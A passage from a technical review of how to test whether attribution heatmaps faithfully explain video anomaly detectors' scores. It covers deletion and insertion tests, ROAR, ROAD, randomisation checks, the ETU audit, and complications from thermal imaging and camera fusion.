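| Deletion, man first | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Insertion, ground first | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Insertion, man first | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.36 |

Deleting half the pixels in the order the ground map ranks them leaves the man standing on summer ground, and the score drops to 0.3. Deleting half in the other map's order removes the man, the fence and the sky but leaves the frozen ground, and the score is still 0.76. The ground map does better on both tests, even though its IoU with a box around the man would be close to zero.

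Both tests use only the heatmap's ranking of the pixels. The curve is the same whether the ground is 1 percent brighter than the man in the heatmap or a hundred times brighter, but an operator would read those two heatmaps very differently. The engineer also needs a random ranking for comparison, because deleting pixels in any order will eventually bring the score down to that of the neutral picture.

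### Pictures the detector has never seen

The main weakness of these tests, as with all masking, is that damaging the picture can itself lower the score, or raise it with a one-class detector. If the score rises, even a perfect map will fail the deletion test.

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, 2026) discusses two remedies. One is ROAR ("remove and retrain"), from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2019). The evaluator deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test picture, trains a new network on the damaged pictures and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on pictures with the same kind of damage, a loss of accuracy is better evidence that the deleted pixels held useful information.

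ROAR takes a lot of computation, because comparing eight attribution methods at five levels of deletion requires training 40 new networks. It also tests these retrained networks, not the one that raised the alert. If an engineer removes the frozen ground from all the footage and retrains, the new detector may learn to respond to frost on the fence and perform just as well. The ROAR result would then make the ground look unimportant, although the original detector relied on it.

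A retrained network can also learn to recognise what was deleted from the shape of the deleted region, such as the outline of a man. Rong, Leemann and colleagues identified this problem in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022). Their test, ROAD, skips retraining and fills each deleted region with values estimated from the surrounding pixels, which makes the outline harder to detect.

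ROAD fills in removed pixels with an estimate based on the pixels around them, which works better for a small object than for a large, even surface. If the removed pixels show a man, the estimate will usually look like the ground behind him. But filling in a patch of frozen ground will produce what looks like more frozen ground, so the score will hardly change and the test won't reveal the cause of the alert.

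### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed testing maps by changing the network instead of the picture. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working towards the input, and recomputed the map at each stage. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that stays the same cannot be explaining what was learned.

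Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed clearly when the network's upper layers were randomised. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every layer on the way back to the pixels, gave almost the same map as before. Its maps mostly trace the edges in a picture, which are there whatever the network has learned.

Researchers later questioned how much the check proves. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that some of its results came from the choice of pictures. When a picture contains one conspicuous object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object. Their maps can then look alike even if the attribution method is sound.

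Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) raised two further problems with the check in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. First, maps that resemble random noise pass easily, so passing is weak evidence of faithfulness. Second, when only the upper layers are randomised, strong signals from the intact lower layers still tend to have a large effect on the output, so a faithful map should keep part of its original pattern. The method whose map changes most is therefore not necessarily the best.

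The check is still a quick way to catch a map that barely depends on the network. For a typical weakly supervised detector, the engineer has to decide which weights to randomise. Such detectors often consist of a large pretrained encoder that supplies features and a small network that turns them into a score. Randomising only the small network shows whether the map depends on what the detector learned about anomalies.

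### Eight methods on one detector

In *Quantitative Evaluation of Video Explainability Methods via Anomaly Localization* (2023), Zhang, Joukovsky and Deligiannis compared eight attribution methods on the same detector, I3D, a convolutional network that processes a block of frames together. They trained it on 20-frame clips from UCSD Ped2 and a second walkway scene, Ped1, with labels for whether each clip contained an anomalous frame. It reached an AUC of 0.933 on test clips. Because it was trained on labelled anomalies, it was closer to an ordinary classifier than to a one-class detector.

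Four of the methods use gradients: integrated gradients, the same with SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy copies, guided backpropagation and GradientSHAP. The other four hide parts of the clip:

- Occlusion with a large block hides 10 frames of an area 52 by 78 pixels at a time.
- Occlusion with a small block hides 4 frames of an area 16 by 24 pixels.
- LIME divides the clip into about 80 regions of similar pixels, hides many combinations of them and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores.
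- KernelSHAP uses the same regions but weights the combinations so that each region's share approximates its average effect over every order of adding the regions.

Zhang and colleagues measured each map's overlap with the annotated anomaly, its faithfulness by deletion and insertion, its stability over time, and runtime. They averaged all results over 40 randomly chosen test clips.

Their deletion and insertion figures run in the opposite direction from the usual ones, because they record the distance from the original score instead of the score itself:

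deletion figure = original score − average score during deletion

insertion figure = original score − average score during insertion

For the map that ranks the frozen ground first, the average score is 0.36 under deletion and 0.60 under insertion, so the deletion figure is 0.8 − 0.36 = 0.44 and the insertion figure is 0.8 − 0.60 = 0.20. A faithful map has a high deletion figure and a low insertion figure.

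| Method | IoU over the clip | Deletion (higher is better) | Insertion (lower is better) | Variation over time (lower is steadier) | Seconds per clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.113 | 0.142 | 0.317 | 0.068 | 10.7 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.101 | 0.074 | 0.376 | 0.078 | 55.7 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.123 | 0.003 | 0.575 | 0.065 | 0.5 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.112 | 0.142 | 0.303 | 0.067 | 2.0 |
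| KernelSHAP | 0.084 | 0.192 | 0.099 | 0.155 | 3.2 |
| LIME | 0.152 | 0.282 | 0.141 | 0.134 | 3.2 |
| Occlusion, large block | 0.097 | 0.299 | 0.146 | 0.121 | 7.9 |
| Occlusion, small block | 0.099 | 0.201 | 0.101 | 0.241 | 623.2 |

All four masching methods beat all four gradient methods on both tests of faithfulness. Part of the gap may come from how Zhang and colleagues chose the deletion steps. They lowered a threshold in 50 equal steps from the brightest value in the map to zero and deleted every pixel above it, rather than deleting an equal share of pixels at each step. If one stray pixel has a value of 1 and all the man's pixels have a value of 0.1, about 45 of the 50 steps delete only the stray pixel. The average drop in score is then small, even though the man's pixels rank next. In this study, gradient maps highlighted individual pixels while masking maps highlighted whole patches,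 so the choice of steps favoured masking.

Deleting the pixels that guided backpropagation marked lowered the score by an average of only 0.003, which is consistent with its failure on the randomised-weights check. Yet it had the second-highest IoU of the eight methods. Occlusion with a large block had the second-lowest IoU but the best deletion result, so an engineer who chose between these two methods by IoU would have picked the less faithful map.

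The maps all overlapped poorly with the true regions. LIME had the highest IoU over a whole clip, at about 0.15, and even that overstates the overlap, because Zhang and colleagues tried 51 thresholds on each map and kept the one that best fitted the true region. In the single frame where each map was brightest, integrated gradients had the highest IoU, at 0.195.

Gradient methods were steadier, meaning that the accuracy of their maps varied less from frame to frame. Zhang and colleagues calculated how well the map for each frame ranked anomalous pixels above the others, then divided the standard deviation of these results by their mean. A method can be steady by this measure and still produce consistently mediocre maps. Guided backpropagation was the steadiest and fastest method, but also the least faithful.

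Runtimes for a 20-frame clip ranged from half a second to more than ten minutes. Occlusion with a small block was the slowest and least steady method. It was also less faithful on the deletion test than occlusion with a large block, which took eight seconds. LIME or occlusion with a large block would be a reasonable choice for an engineer examining an alert from this detector. The comparison did not test whether the same holds for a one-class detector, which may score a blurred patch as anomalous because of the blur itself.

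### When the background raises the score

Faithfulness matters most when a detector relies on something other than the event. Liu and Ma (2019), in *Exploring Background-bias for Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos*, found that networks trained to recognise anomalies tend to rely on the background. If many robbery videos come from shops, a network can learn to raise the score for counters and tills.

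Liu and Ma tried to correct this by training a network with boxes that showed where the event was. According to figures compiled by Abdulaziz and colleagues, the network reached an AUC of 82.0 percent and a TIoU of 16.4 percent on UCF-Crime. The best ordinary network in the same comparison reached 78.9 and 12.2 percent. The boxes helped, but the network still located the event poorly.

If a detector scores a robbery highly because of the counter, a map that lights up the counter and leaves the robber dark is faithful but implausible. The map exposes a fault in the detector, but an operator would think the map was broken, and its IoU would be poor. A designer who adjusts the map until it covers the robber will improve the IoU and hide the fault. Painting out the robber and running the detector again, as with the man at the fence, would show whether the map is right.

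The background can include movement. *Unbiased Multiple Instance Learning for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* describes a detector that was more sensitive to drastic motion around an act of vandalism than to the subtle vandalism itself. A faithful map would mark the surrounding motion.

Some properties that affect the score have no location in the frame. Abdulaziz and Bondarev calculated, for one property at a time, the probability that normal footage with the property outscores normal footage without it, where 0.5 again means no difference. For resolution, the probability was between 0.56 and 0.71 for every detector. For colour encoding, it was between 0.17 and 0.47, and at 0.17 greyscale footage outscored colour footage in 83 percent of pairs. Crowd density and the type of location also affected most detectors' scores, though less strongly.

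A heatmap is a poor way to show such a cause. If low contrast or coarse resolution raises the score, the effect comes from the whole picture, so a faithful map would be faint everywhere. The map would highlight some random part if the display stretched its colours. An engineer would learn more by changing the property, for example by converting a colour clip to greyscale and comparing the scores.

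Abdulaziz and Bondarev trace these effects mainly to the encoder. A very simple scoring network on I3D features showed nearly the same preference for greyscale (0.22) as the most affected detector (0.17). They also found that, apart from colour encoding, the effects seldom inflated the scores of anomalous frames specifically, so they mostly cancelled out in the pooled AUC. That cancellation doesn't help a guard who watches a single camera of a type that scores high.

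A detector can get better at identifying anomalous frames while getting worse at locating the anomaly within them. When Abdulaziz and colleagues changed their detector to fade patches out gradually instead of discarding them, its average precision rose from 37.1 to 42.8 percent over frames but fell from 25.8 to 18.7 percent over patches. They suggest that gradual fading let the network take a shortcut, since it never had to select a location.

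### ETU

D'Amicantonio, who developed Region-VAD, and Bondarev propose ETU ("Explain The Unexplainable"), an audit method that changes the content of a video rather than its pixels. It works on the features that a detector receives from its encoder, without retraining the detector.

ETU represents each video as a graph with three kinds of node: agents, their actions and the outcomes of those actions. For a burglary, the graph might link a person to smashing a window and then to a broken window. The method has these steps:

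1. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, watches each training video at one frame per second and lists its agents, actions and outcomes. The instructions forbid it to name categories such as robbery and tell it to include ordinary events.
2. A network learns to predict this graph from the video's features alone, choosing each node from 32 learned prototypes of its kind. It then compresses the graph into a vector of 512 numbers. No language model is needed after training.
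3. A diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise step by step, learns to restore noisy features with the graph vector as a guide. Its only training goal is to reproduce the original features from the complete graph.
4. To audit a detector, ETU adds noise to a test video's features and restores them twice, once with the complete graph and once with some nodes removed or replaced.
5. The detector scores both versions, and ETU compares its performance over the whole test set:

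change = AUC with the complete graph − AUC with the altered graph

On XD-Violence, average precision takes the place of AUC. A positive change means that the detector ranked frames less well without the missing content.

The main alteration removes every outcome together with the actions and agents that led to it. Another replaces nodes with random ones from other videos, which in effect puts different content into the scene. As a control, ETU removes the same number of nodes at random. The table shows how many AUC points six detectors lost on UCF-Crime with CLIP features. A negative number means AUC rose.

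| Detector | Restored with complete graph | Outcome chains removed | Random nodes removed | Scene content replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGFN | 0.09 | 6.78 | −1.45 | 37.49 |
| UR-DMU | 0.13 | 5.21 | −0.68 | 4.03 |
| RTFM | −0.10 | 6.77 | 0.86 | 16.48 |
| DSANet | 0.16 | 4.23 | −1.22 | 37.52 |
| VadCLIP | 0.03 | 6.47 | 1.13 | 22.58 |
| GlanceVAD | 0.30 | 5.09 | 0.37 | 31.75 |

Restoring the features with nothing removed lowered AUC very little compared with the original features (first column of results). Removing the outcome chains lowered it by 4.2 to 6.8 points more than restoration alone, while removing random nodes made little difference. For all six detectors, AUC fell more when the outcome chains were removed than when random nodes were. The 95 percent confidence intervals for this difference all excluded zero, although VadCLIP's was wide, from 0.5 to 22.8 points.

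The size of the change to the features does not explain why random removal had less effect. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev measured how far each alteration moved the features. In the median video, random removal moved them further (a mean squared error of 0.020, compared with 0.009), yet it left AUC almost unchanged on average. In anomalous videos, the two alterations moved the features about equally far.

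These controls cover only the removal of outcome chains. The drops of more than 30 points from replacing scene content were not compared with the effect of a random change of equal size, so some of the loss may occur simply because the new features are further from the detector's training data.

### What the audit depends on

The gap between removing outcome chains and removing random nodes appears only when one of the graph network's training objectives pushes the vector for a graph without its outcome chains away from the vector for the complete graph. When D'Amicantonio and Bondarev left out this objective, both kinds of removal had small, indistinguishable effects, even though the network still predicted the nodes about as accurately.

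When the diffusion model was given a similar goal as well, the audit failed in another way. Removing random nodes now lowered the detectors' AUC by 10 to 42 points, and the outcome chains clearly mattered more than random nodes for only one of the six detectors. The diffusion model had learned to produce strange features for any unfamiliar graph, and the detectors reacted to those features. A test without random controls would have missed this problem, which also affects deleted pixels.

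Keeping the goal in the graph network alone avoids that failure, but the graph network learns from the same video labels as the detectors, because the goal applies differently to normal and anomalous videos. Removing the outcome chains might therefore remove a particular event and also push the features of an anomalous video towards those of normal videos in general. The controls rule out an explanation based on how far the features moved, but not one based on the direction.

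D'Amicantonio and Bondarev state several limits themselves:

- ETU cannot measure reliance on the background. Removing nodes outside the outcome chains had almost no effect with CLIP features, but the training makes the graph vector insensitive to such nodes, so this says nothing about the detector. ETU therefore cannot check what Liu and Ma found.
- The outcome chains include ordinary outcomes as well as anomalous ones.
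- The graph depends on the language model that produced the training examples. Two models mostly agreed on the nodes in a video but seldom on the links. Their agreement on links, measured by F1, was 0.14 to 0.25 for the same video and 0.11 to 0.17 for different videos of the same kind of event.
- The result describes a detector over a whole dataset and does not explain a single alert.

Examples from single videos show why the last limit matters. Removing the node "Man" changed a detector's average precision by less than 0.01 in one scene of a film, but lowered it from 0.600 to 0.399 in another scene of the same film. Sometimes a removal lowers every score in a video but raises average precision, because it improves how the frames are ranked. Over the whole UCF-Crime test set, removing one node from an outcome chain slightly raised AUC for all six detectors, so ETU can't identify which agent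 or action mattered.

ETU also produces no map. It can show that a detector's performance depends on the agents, actions and outcomes in its graphs, but it would not show an operator why the alarm sounded at the depot. It might still help an engineer choose between detectors. In a video of an arrest, removing the outcome chains lowered DSANet's score in every segment, while UR-DMU's score was either at its ceiling or collapsed, so the two detectors would behave very differently around an alert threshold.

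### Captions and scores

Some systems give a written explanation with the anomaly score, which an operator may find easier to trust than a heatmap. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev tested one of these, the vision-language system Holmes-VAU, on three sample videos, first with its normal prompt and then with an instruction to leave out part of the scene.

In a robbery video, the new prompt told the system to ignore one of the people. The explanation changed but still mentioned that person, and the anomaly scores were nearly identical. In an earthquake video, the original explanation reported a car accident, while the explanation from a prompt that excluded the earthquake described a normal street. The scores stayed below 0.2 with both prompts. In a storm video, neither the explanation nor the scores changed much.

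The scores stayed the same when the researchers changed the prompt, which shows that the written reason was not part of the calculation. The reason could still be correct, because the video had not changed and a score that depends only on the pixels should not change either. The earthquake video is better evidence of a mismatch, since the system described an accident while its score indicated nothing unusual. Three videos are too few to estimate how often this happens.

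An engineer would have to edit the video to test whether a description gives the reason for a score. If the caption attributes an alert to a man forcing a door, she can replace the man with the empty doorway and see whether the score falls. A system can also be designed to avoid the problem. VERA, the vision-language system that labelled every frame of Street Scene normal, uses learned questions about a video to calculate the score. The wording of those questions therefore affects the score, although that does not guarantee that VERA's answers are correct.

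### Whether attribution maps show only correlation

Occlusion, RISE and LIME test what the score depends on by hiding part of the input and running the detector again, just as ETU alters the features and runs it again. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev are therefore too broad when they argue that attribution maps such as Grad-CAM capture spatial correlation instead of what the score depends on. If replacing a patch with summer ground lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.3, the replacement caused the drop. The engineer may not know whether the cold, the texture or the edge of the pasted patch was responsible, but ETU's results also have a problem of interpretation.

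Gradients also describe how the score responds to a change in the input, so they don't measure correlation either. Saturation and Grad-CAM's averaging can make that description wrong, but these are errors in estimating the score's dependence on the input.

An experiment in the appendix to the ETU paper supports this view. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev deleted a tenth of the numbers in the feature vectors and measured the change in AUC. On UCF-Crime, deleting those with the largest gradients lowered the AUC of four detectors by 3.3 to 25.0 points, while deleting a random tenth changed it by less than 0.7 points, so the gradients had identified features that performance depended on. The effect was weaker on XD-Violence, where AUC fell by 1.4 to 6.3 points for three of the detectors and rose by 0.9 points for MGFN. The experiment tested features rather than locations in the picture, and the researchers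 present it only to give a sense of scale.

This criticism applies more strongly to displays that are computed without the anomaly score, such as attention rollout or a box from a separate person detector. Testing a map is also harder when the detector takes precomputed features as input, as many do. An engineer who has only those features cannot mask a pixel and measure how the score changes. She also needs the encoder, and has to run the altered video through both the encoder and the detector.

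Masking also doesn't show which aspect of a region mattered. Hiding the man at the fence removes his shape, clothing and movement together. An engineer can separate some of these with more specific edits, such as freezing him in one position, which removes his movement but keeps his shape. If only edits that remove his movement lower the score, a box around him marks the right place but doesn't show that the detector was responding to his movement.

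## Infrared video, and detectors that combine infrared with visible video

The methods for making and testing maps can also be used on infrared video, but thermal images change what a map shows and how easy the map is to misread. When a detector combines infrared with visible video, there is also the question of which sensor caused the high score.

### What a thermal picture does to a map

A thermal picture has little texture. A man at a fence is a patch of nearly even brightness, and his outline is often the strongest edge in the frame. A map that only traces edges, as guided backpropagation maps tend to, would therefore seem to pick him out. The randomised-weights check is also harder to interpret, because a single warm figure on cold ground is the kind of picture for which Yona and Greenfeld argued that trained and random networks can give similar maps.

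The thermal contrast between a person and the ground changes over the day and night because the ground warms in the sun and cools after dark. At thermal crossover, the ground matches an object's apparent temperature. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) uses 318 paired thermal and visible videos of drones, 60 percent of which have a thermal crossover label.

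The effect is visible in an integrated gradients map. Suppose the man's pixels have a value of 0.8, the empty baseline frame has 0.5 in the same place, and the average gradient is 2. Each pixel then gets an attribution of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. If the ground warms until the baseline is also 0.8, the attribution falls to 0 and the man disappears from the map. The map is still faithful, because there is no contrast for the detector to use. If the ground warms further, the man appears darker than his surroundings. A one-class detector trained on people who appear bright may now give him a high score for being dark, and the map marks the same place for a different reason.

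Slower changes affect the whole frame. In *Seasons in Drift*, Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues (2021) published the harbour footage on which Liu and colleagues tested autoencoders. It contains 298 hours of video from eight months, at 384 by 288 pixels. Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues trained several networks on February images and measured the mean squared error in other months. The table compares a plain autoencoder with two versions of MNAD, a network that stores typical patterns of normal activity.

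| Network | January | April | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.0042 | 0.0109 | 0.0147 |
| MNAD, rebuilding the frame | 0.0015 | 0.0041 | 0.0048 |
| MNAD, predicting the next frame | 0.0007 | 0.0006 | 0.0007 |

An intruder 10 pixels wide and 30 high covers 300 of the frame's 110,592 pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, he can add at most 0.0027 to the mean error. The plain autoencoder's mean error rises by 0.0105 between January and August, almost four times as much, so seasonal change would account for most of the error in an August map.

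The predicting network's error stays steady, probably because extra connections carry the background through to the output. Its error had a correlation of 0.68 with activity in the scene and only 0.11 with temperature, compared with 0.27 and 0.68 for the plain autoencoder. A bright patch on its map is therefore more likely to be something that moved. But Nikolov and colleagues measured errors without labelled anomalies, and the extra connections may carry an intruder through as well. They also reduced the August error of the rebuilding version from 0.0048 to 0.0025 by adding a week of fresh footage, from March, to the training set.

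Puddles left by rain change how a scene reflects heat, so a person standing at a fence can appear twice in infrared video, once at the fence and once in the water in front of it. A map that marks the puddle may be faithful, since the reflection is in the pixels the detector received, but a guard who follows the map will look in the wrong place.

Converting heat measurements to grey levels can spread a local change over the whole picture. *TriNetra* (Bhise, Ahirrao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds people and vehicles with a thermal and a visible camera. It clips each thermal frame to the range between its 1st and 99th percentiles before adjusting the contrast. Suppose a conversion of this type maps the range from 0 to 10 degrees onto 0 to 1, so that ground at 5 degrees has a value of 0.5. A truck drives in, with an engine at 40 degrees that fills 3 percent of the frame.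 The range now runs from 0 to 40 degrees, and the ground's value drops to 0.125 although its temperature hasn't changed. An error map would show errors across the ground, although the truck is the cause. To test this, an engineer has to remove the truck from the raw measurements and repeat the conversion, because painting it out of the finished picture would leave the ground at 0.125.

### A coloured heatmap on a false-colour picture

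Many thermal displays use false colour, for example blue for cold and red for hot. Attribution heatmaps often use similar colours. If a system lays one over the other, the operator cannot tell whether a red patch beside the fence is a hot generator or a region that raised the score. A map that uses red for regions that raised the score and blue for regions that lowered it is even more confusing, because both colours already represent temperatures in the thermal picture. Showing the thermal picture in greyscale, or drawing only an outline around the marked region, avoids this problem.

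The display can also hide what the detector used. Yang, Li and Liang (2026), in *Aligned Radiometric RGB-Thermal Fusion for UAV Facade Anomaly Screening*, point out that the usual rendering of thermal images can obscure weak temperature contrasts. Their detector, which inspects still drone pictures of building facades, receives local contrast computed from the 16-bit temperature measurements, with a sign that distinguishes hotter spots from colder ones. This improved the detection of delamination, where layers of the facade separate, but did not improve overall accuracy over visible pictures alone. A correct map for such a detector could mark a piece of wall that looks uniform on the operator's screen.

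### Scoring each object by appearance and motion

A detector can avoid much of the trouble with the background by scoring objects and ignoring the rest of the frame. Gaus, Bhowmik and colleagues (2023), in *Region-Based Appearance and Flow Characteristics for Anomaly Detection in Infrared Surveillance Imagery*, built such a system for the harbour footage:

1. Faster R-CNN, the object-recognition network that Szymanowicz and colleagues also used, draws a box around each object. The system keeps the box and discards the object's name.
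2. A second network estimates optical flow between the previous frame and the current one.
3. For each box, the system stacks three layers: the thermal picture, the horizontal movement and the vertical movement.
4. A one-class detector gives the stack an anomaly score.

Gaus and colleagues trained on 17,109 normal objects from 13 February, the coldest day in the footage. ChaLearn's *Track description*, written for a competition on the same footage, says that day was chosen because the thermal appearance of objects varies least in the cold. The researchers compared five one-class detectors, with and without the two motion layers. The table gives the AUC over objects.

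| Detector | How it scores an object | Thermal only | Thermal and motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFKDE | How rare its features are | 0.980 | 0.998 |
| FastFlow | How rare its features are | 0.984 | 0.999 |
| GANomaly | Error in rebuilding its features | 0.788 | 1.000 |
| RD | Teacher-student difference | 0.468 | 0.912 |
| STFPM | Teacher-student difference | 0.467 | 1.000 |

Adding motion improved every detector, including the two teacher-student designs, which had scored slightly below chance without it. But the near-perfect scores are weak evidence of how well the detectors would find real anomalies at the harbour. The footage has no anomaly labels, so Gaus and colleagues used anomalous objects cut by hand from another thermal dataset. Any difference in camera, distance or frame interval between the two datasets would change the appearance and flow of all those objects, and a detector could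 use that difference alone to separate them from the harbour's pedestrians.

The paper's other measures are also less impressive than they look, because its accuracy, precision and recall together imply that nearly nine tenths of the test objects belonged to one class. Assigning every object to that class would have given an accuracy of about 0.89. RD's accuracy on thermal images alone was 0.867, which is below this baseline and consistent with its AUC of 0.468.

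As with Region-VAD's rectangle, the score comes mainly from what is inside the box. But the flow network processes the full frame, so some information from outside the box can affect the score, and an object that Faster R-CNN misses gets no score.

The box also does not show whether appearance or movement was unusual. In one example, the detector classed a pedestrian as normal from appearance alone but flagged him when the motion layers were added, because he was walking in an unusual direction. In another, it raised a false alarm over an ordinary walker. Gaus and colleagues trace such false alarms to swinging limbs, which move fast but cover only small parts of the body, whereas most real anomalies had unusual flow across their whole surface. An operator would see the same box for the real anomaly and the false alarm. To test whether appearance or movement caused an alert, an engineer could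 replace the object's motion layers with those of an ordinary walker and score it again, leaving the thermal image unchanged.

### Attribution methods on infrared pictures

Two studies from the Fraunhofer institute IOSB in Germany tested attribution maps on infrared input, in tasks other than anomaly detection. In *A Comparison of Deep Saliency Map Generators on Multispectral Data*, Bayer, Münch and Arens (2021) trained a separate object-recognition network on pictures from each of four cameras (visible, short-wave infrared, mid-wave infrared and long-wave infrared), and a fifth on visible and mid-wave pictures together. The pictures show a university site by day and night.

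For the highest-scoring box in each test picture, they made maps with Grad-CAM, RISE and SIDU. SIDU uses the network's own feature maps as masks, and gives more weight to masks whose outputs are close to the original output and unlike those from other masks. They then ran the deletion test, where lower is better, and the insertion test, where higher is better. Each cell in the table gives the deletion score, then the insertion score.

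| Training pictures | Grad-CAM | RISE | SIDU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 0.22, 0.30 | 0.13, 0.34 | 0.11, 0.38 |
| Short-wave | 0.23, 0.34 | 0.12, 0.34 | 0.10, 0.38 |
| Mid-wave | 0.47, 0.47 | 0.15, 0.54 | 0.13, 0.58 |
| Long-wave | 0.53, 0.52 | 0.17, 0.61 | 0.15, 0.61 |
| Visible and mid-wave | 0.60, 0.53 | 0.25, 0.64 | 0.20, 0.67 |

Long-wave pictures did better than visible ones on insertion and worse on deletion with every map method. A more confident network would produce the same pattern. If one network scores a box at 0.4 and another scores it at 0.8, and their curves have the same shape, the areas under the second network's insertion and deletion curves are both twice as large. The insertion figures are therefore weak evidence that maps work better on long-wave pictures. Dividing each area by the original score would give a fairer comparison.

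The same applies to the network trained on both infrared and visible images. Bayer and colleagues found that its maps were more focused and that the areas RISE highlighted fitted the object's shape more closely. But all three methods had worse deletion scores with this network than with either camera alone.

Bayer, Münch and Arens (2022) moved on to video in *Deep Saliency Map Generators for Multispectral Video Classification*. The task was to recognise eight actions, such as waving, performed by ten actors in front of a thermal and a visible camera. They used two networks: 3D-ResNet 18, which processes a block of frames together, and PAN, which has a separate stream for motion. Every network reached a test accuracy of 0.9. The table gives the insertion figures.

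| Map and network | Infrared input, trained on infrared | Infrared input, trained on both | Visible input, trained on visible | Visible input, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, 3D-ResNet | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| RISE, 3D-ResNet | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| SIDU, 3D-ResNet | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM, PAN | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| RISE, PAN | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
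| SIDU, PAN | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.79 |

Joint training raised the insertion score in eleven of the twelve comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. This time the deletion score mostly improved too, although for Grad-CAM on infrared input with the 3D-ResNet it fell only from 0.16 to 0.15.

The values vary widely from clip to clip. For the rise from 0.71 to 0.83, the standard deviations were 0.31 and 0.25. With 100 independent clips in each group, the gap of 0.12 would be about three standard errors, which is fairly convincing. With 20 clips in each group, it would be only about 1.3. The consistent direction across methods and networks is some evidence of a real difference, but all the comparisons come from the same ten actors.

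The gain may also come more from the network than from the maps. The insertion test starts from a blurred clip, and a network trained on video from both cameras may recognise blurred clips more easily. That would raise the insertion score for any map, even one with its pixels in random order.

The two studies differ on which method is best. Grad-CAM had the worst deletion figures in the first, but in the second it matched or beat RISE and SIDU in most insertion comparisons. RISE's results on video depended heavily on its settings. With the 3D-ResNet on visible clips, its insertion figure was 0.64 when each clip was divided into two periods and 0.43 when each was divided into eight. An engineer with a thermal anomaly detector can't simply adopt the method that scored best in either study.

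In these studies, joint training means that one network learned from both visible and infrared images but received only one kind at a time. Each map therefore explains a score from a single camera, rather than from two cameras combined.

### One shared map or one for each camera

When a system computes a single score from both cameras, the stage at which it merges their data determines which maps an engineer can make.

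In early fusion, the visible and infrared images enter the network as one input. For example, the facade detector of Yang, Li and Liang takes red, green, blue and thermal contrast as four channels. Grad-CAM then gives one shared map, because every feature map may already mix data from the two cameras. Integrated gradients can still separate the two cameras' contributions, because it gives each input value an attribution and the engineer can add up the attributions for the thermal channel alone. Masking can also hide a patch in one camera's image and leave it unmasked in the other.

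In middle fusion, each camera has its own branch of the network, and the branches merge further on. TriNetra merges them like this:

merged features = visible features + B(a × r × thermal features)

B is a small trained network, a is a number learned in training, and r is a score from 0 to 1 for how reliable the thermal frame is. The engineer gets a separate map for each camera if she computes Grad-CAM inside the two branches, or one shared map if she computes it after the merge.

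The value of r is the average of five properties of the thermal frame, including contrast, sharpness and how few pixels are saturated. It does not measure how much the thermal camera contributed to the result. On clean frames it stays near 0.78, however the detector uses the thermal features, and severe saturation lowers it to 0.53. When Bhise and colleagues damaged the thermal frames, the system reached a detection accuracy (mAP) of 43.6 percent with r in use and 25.0 percent with the thermal branch shut off, so the detector still depended heavily on frames with a lowered r.

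Late fusion runs a complete detector on each camera and combines the two scores, so there are always two maps. The rule for combining the scores determines how much each map matters. If the visible camera scores 0.3 and the thermal camera 0.8, the average is 0.55, of which 0.15 comes from the visible camera and 0.40 from the thermal one. If the system takes the maximum instead, the score is 0.8 and the visible map explains none of it. Late fusion can also miss an anomaly that exists only in the combination of the two views. For example, a dummy propped against a fence may look like an ordinary person in the visible video and an ordinary cold object in the thermal video.

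### When the cameras do not line up

A map shared by the infrared and visible frames relies on each pixel showing the same thing in both. Often it doesn't, according to Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *Mitigating the Impact of Prominent Position Shift in Drone-based RGBT Object Detection*, because the cameras sit in different places, have different fields of view and resolutions, and take their pictures at slightly different moments. The resulting shift can vary in direction and distance even within one pair of frames.

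Part of the variation follows from distance:

shift in pixels = focal length in pixels × gap between the cameras × (1/distance of the object − 1/distance at which the pictures line up)

Suppose the cameras are 0.2 metres apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and their images line up at 50 metres. A man 10 metres away is displaced between the images by 1,000 × 0.2 × (0.10 − 0.02) = 16 pixels. If he is half a metre wide, he covers 50 pixels, so a box that fits him perfectly in the thermal image has an IoU of 34/66, or 0.52, when copied onto the visible image. At 100 metres he is only 5 pixels wide, so a displacement of 2 pixels lowers the IoU to 3/7, or 0.43. This displacement is in the opposite direction, so no single shift of the box can correct the error at both distances.

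A delay between the thermal and visible frames can put the box on the wrong person. If the man runs along the fence at 5 metres a second and the thermal frame is 0.2 seconds old, he has moved a metre since it was taken. A guard chasing him a metre behind is now where he was, so a box that was correct on the thermal frame surrounds the guard on the visible one.

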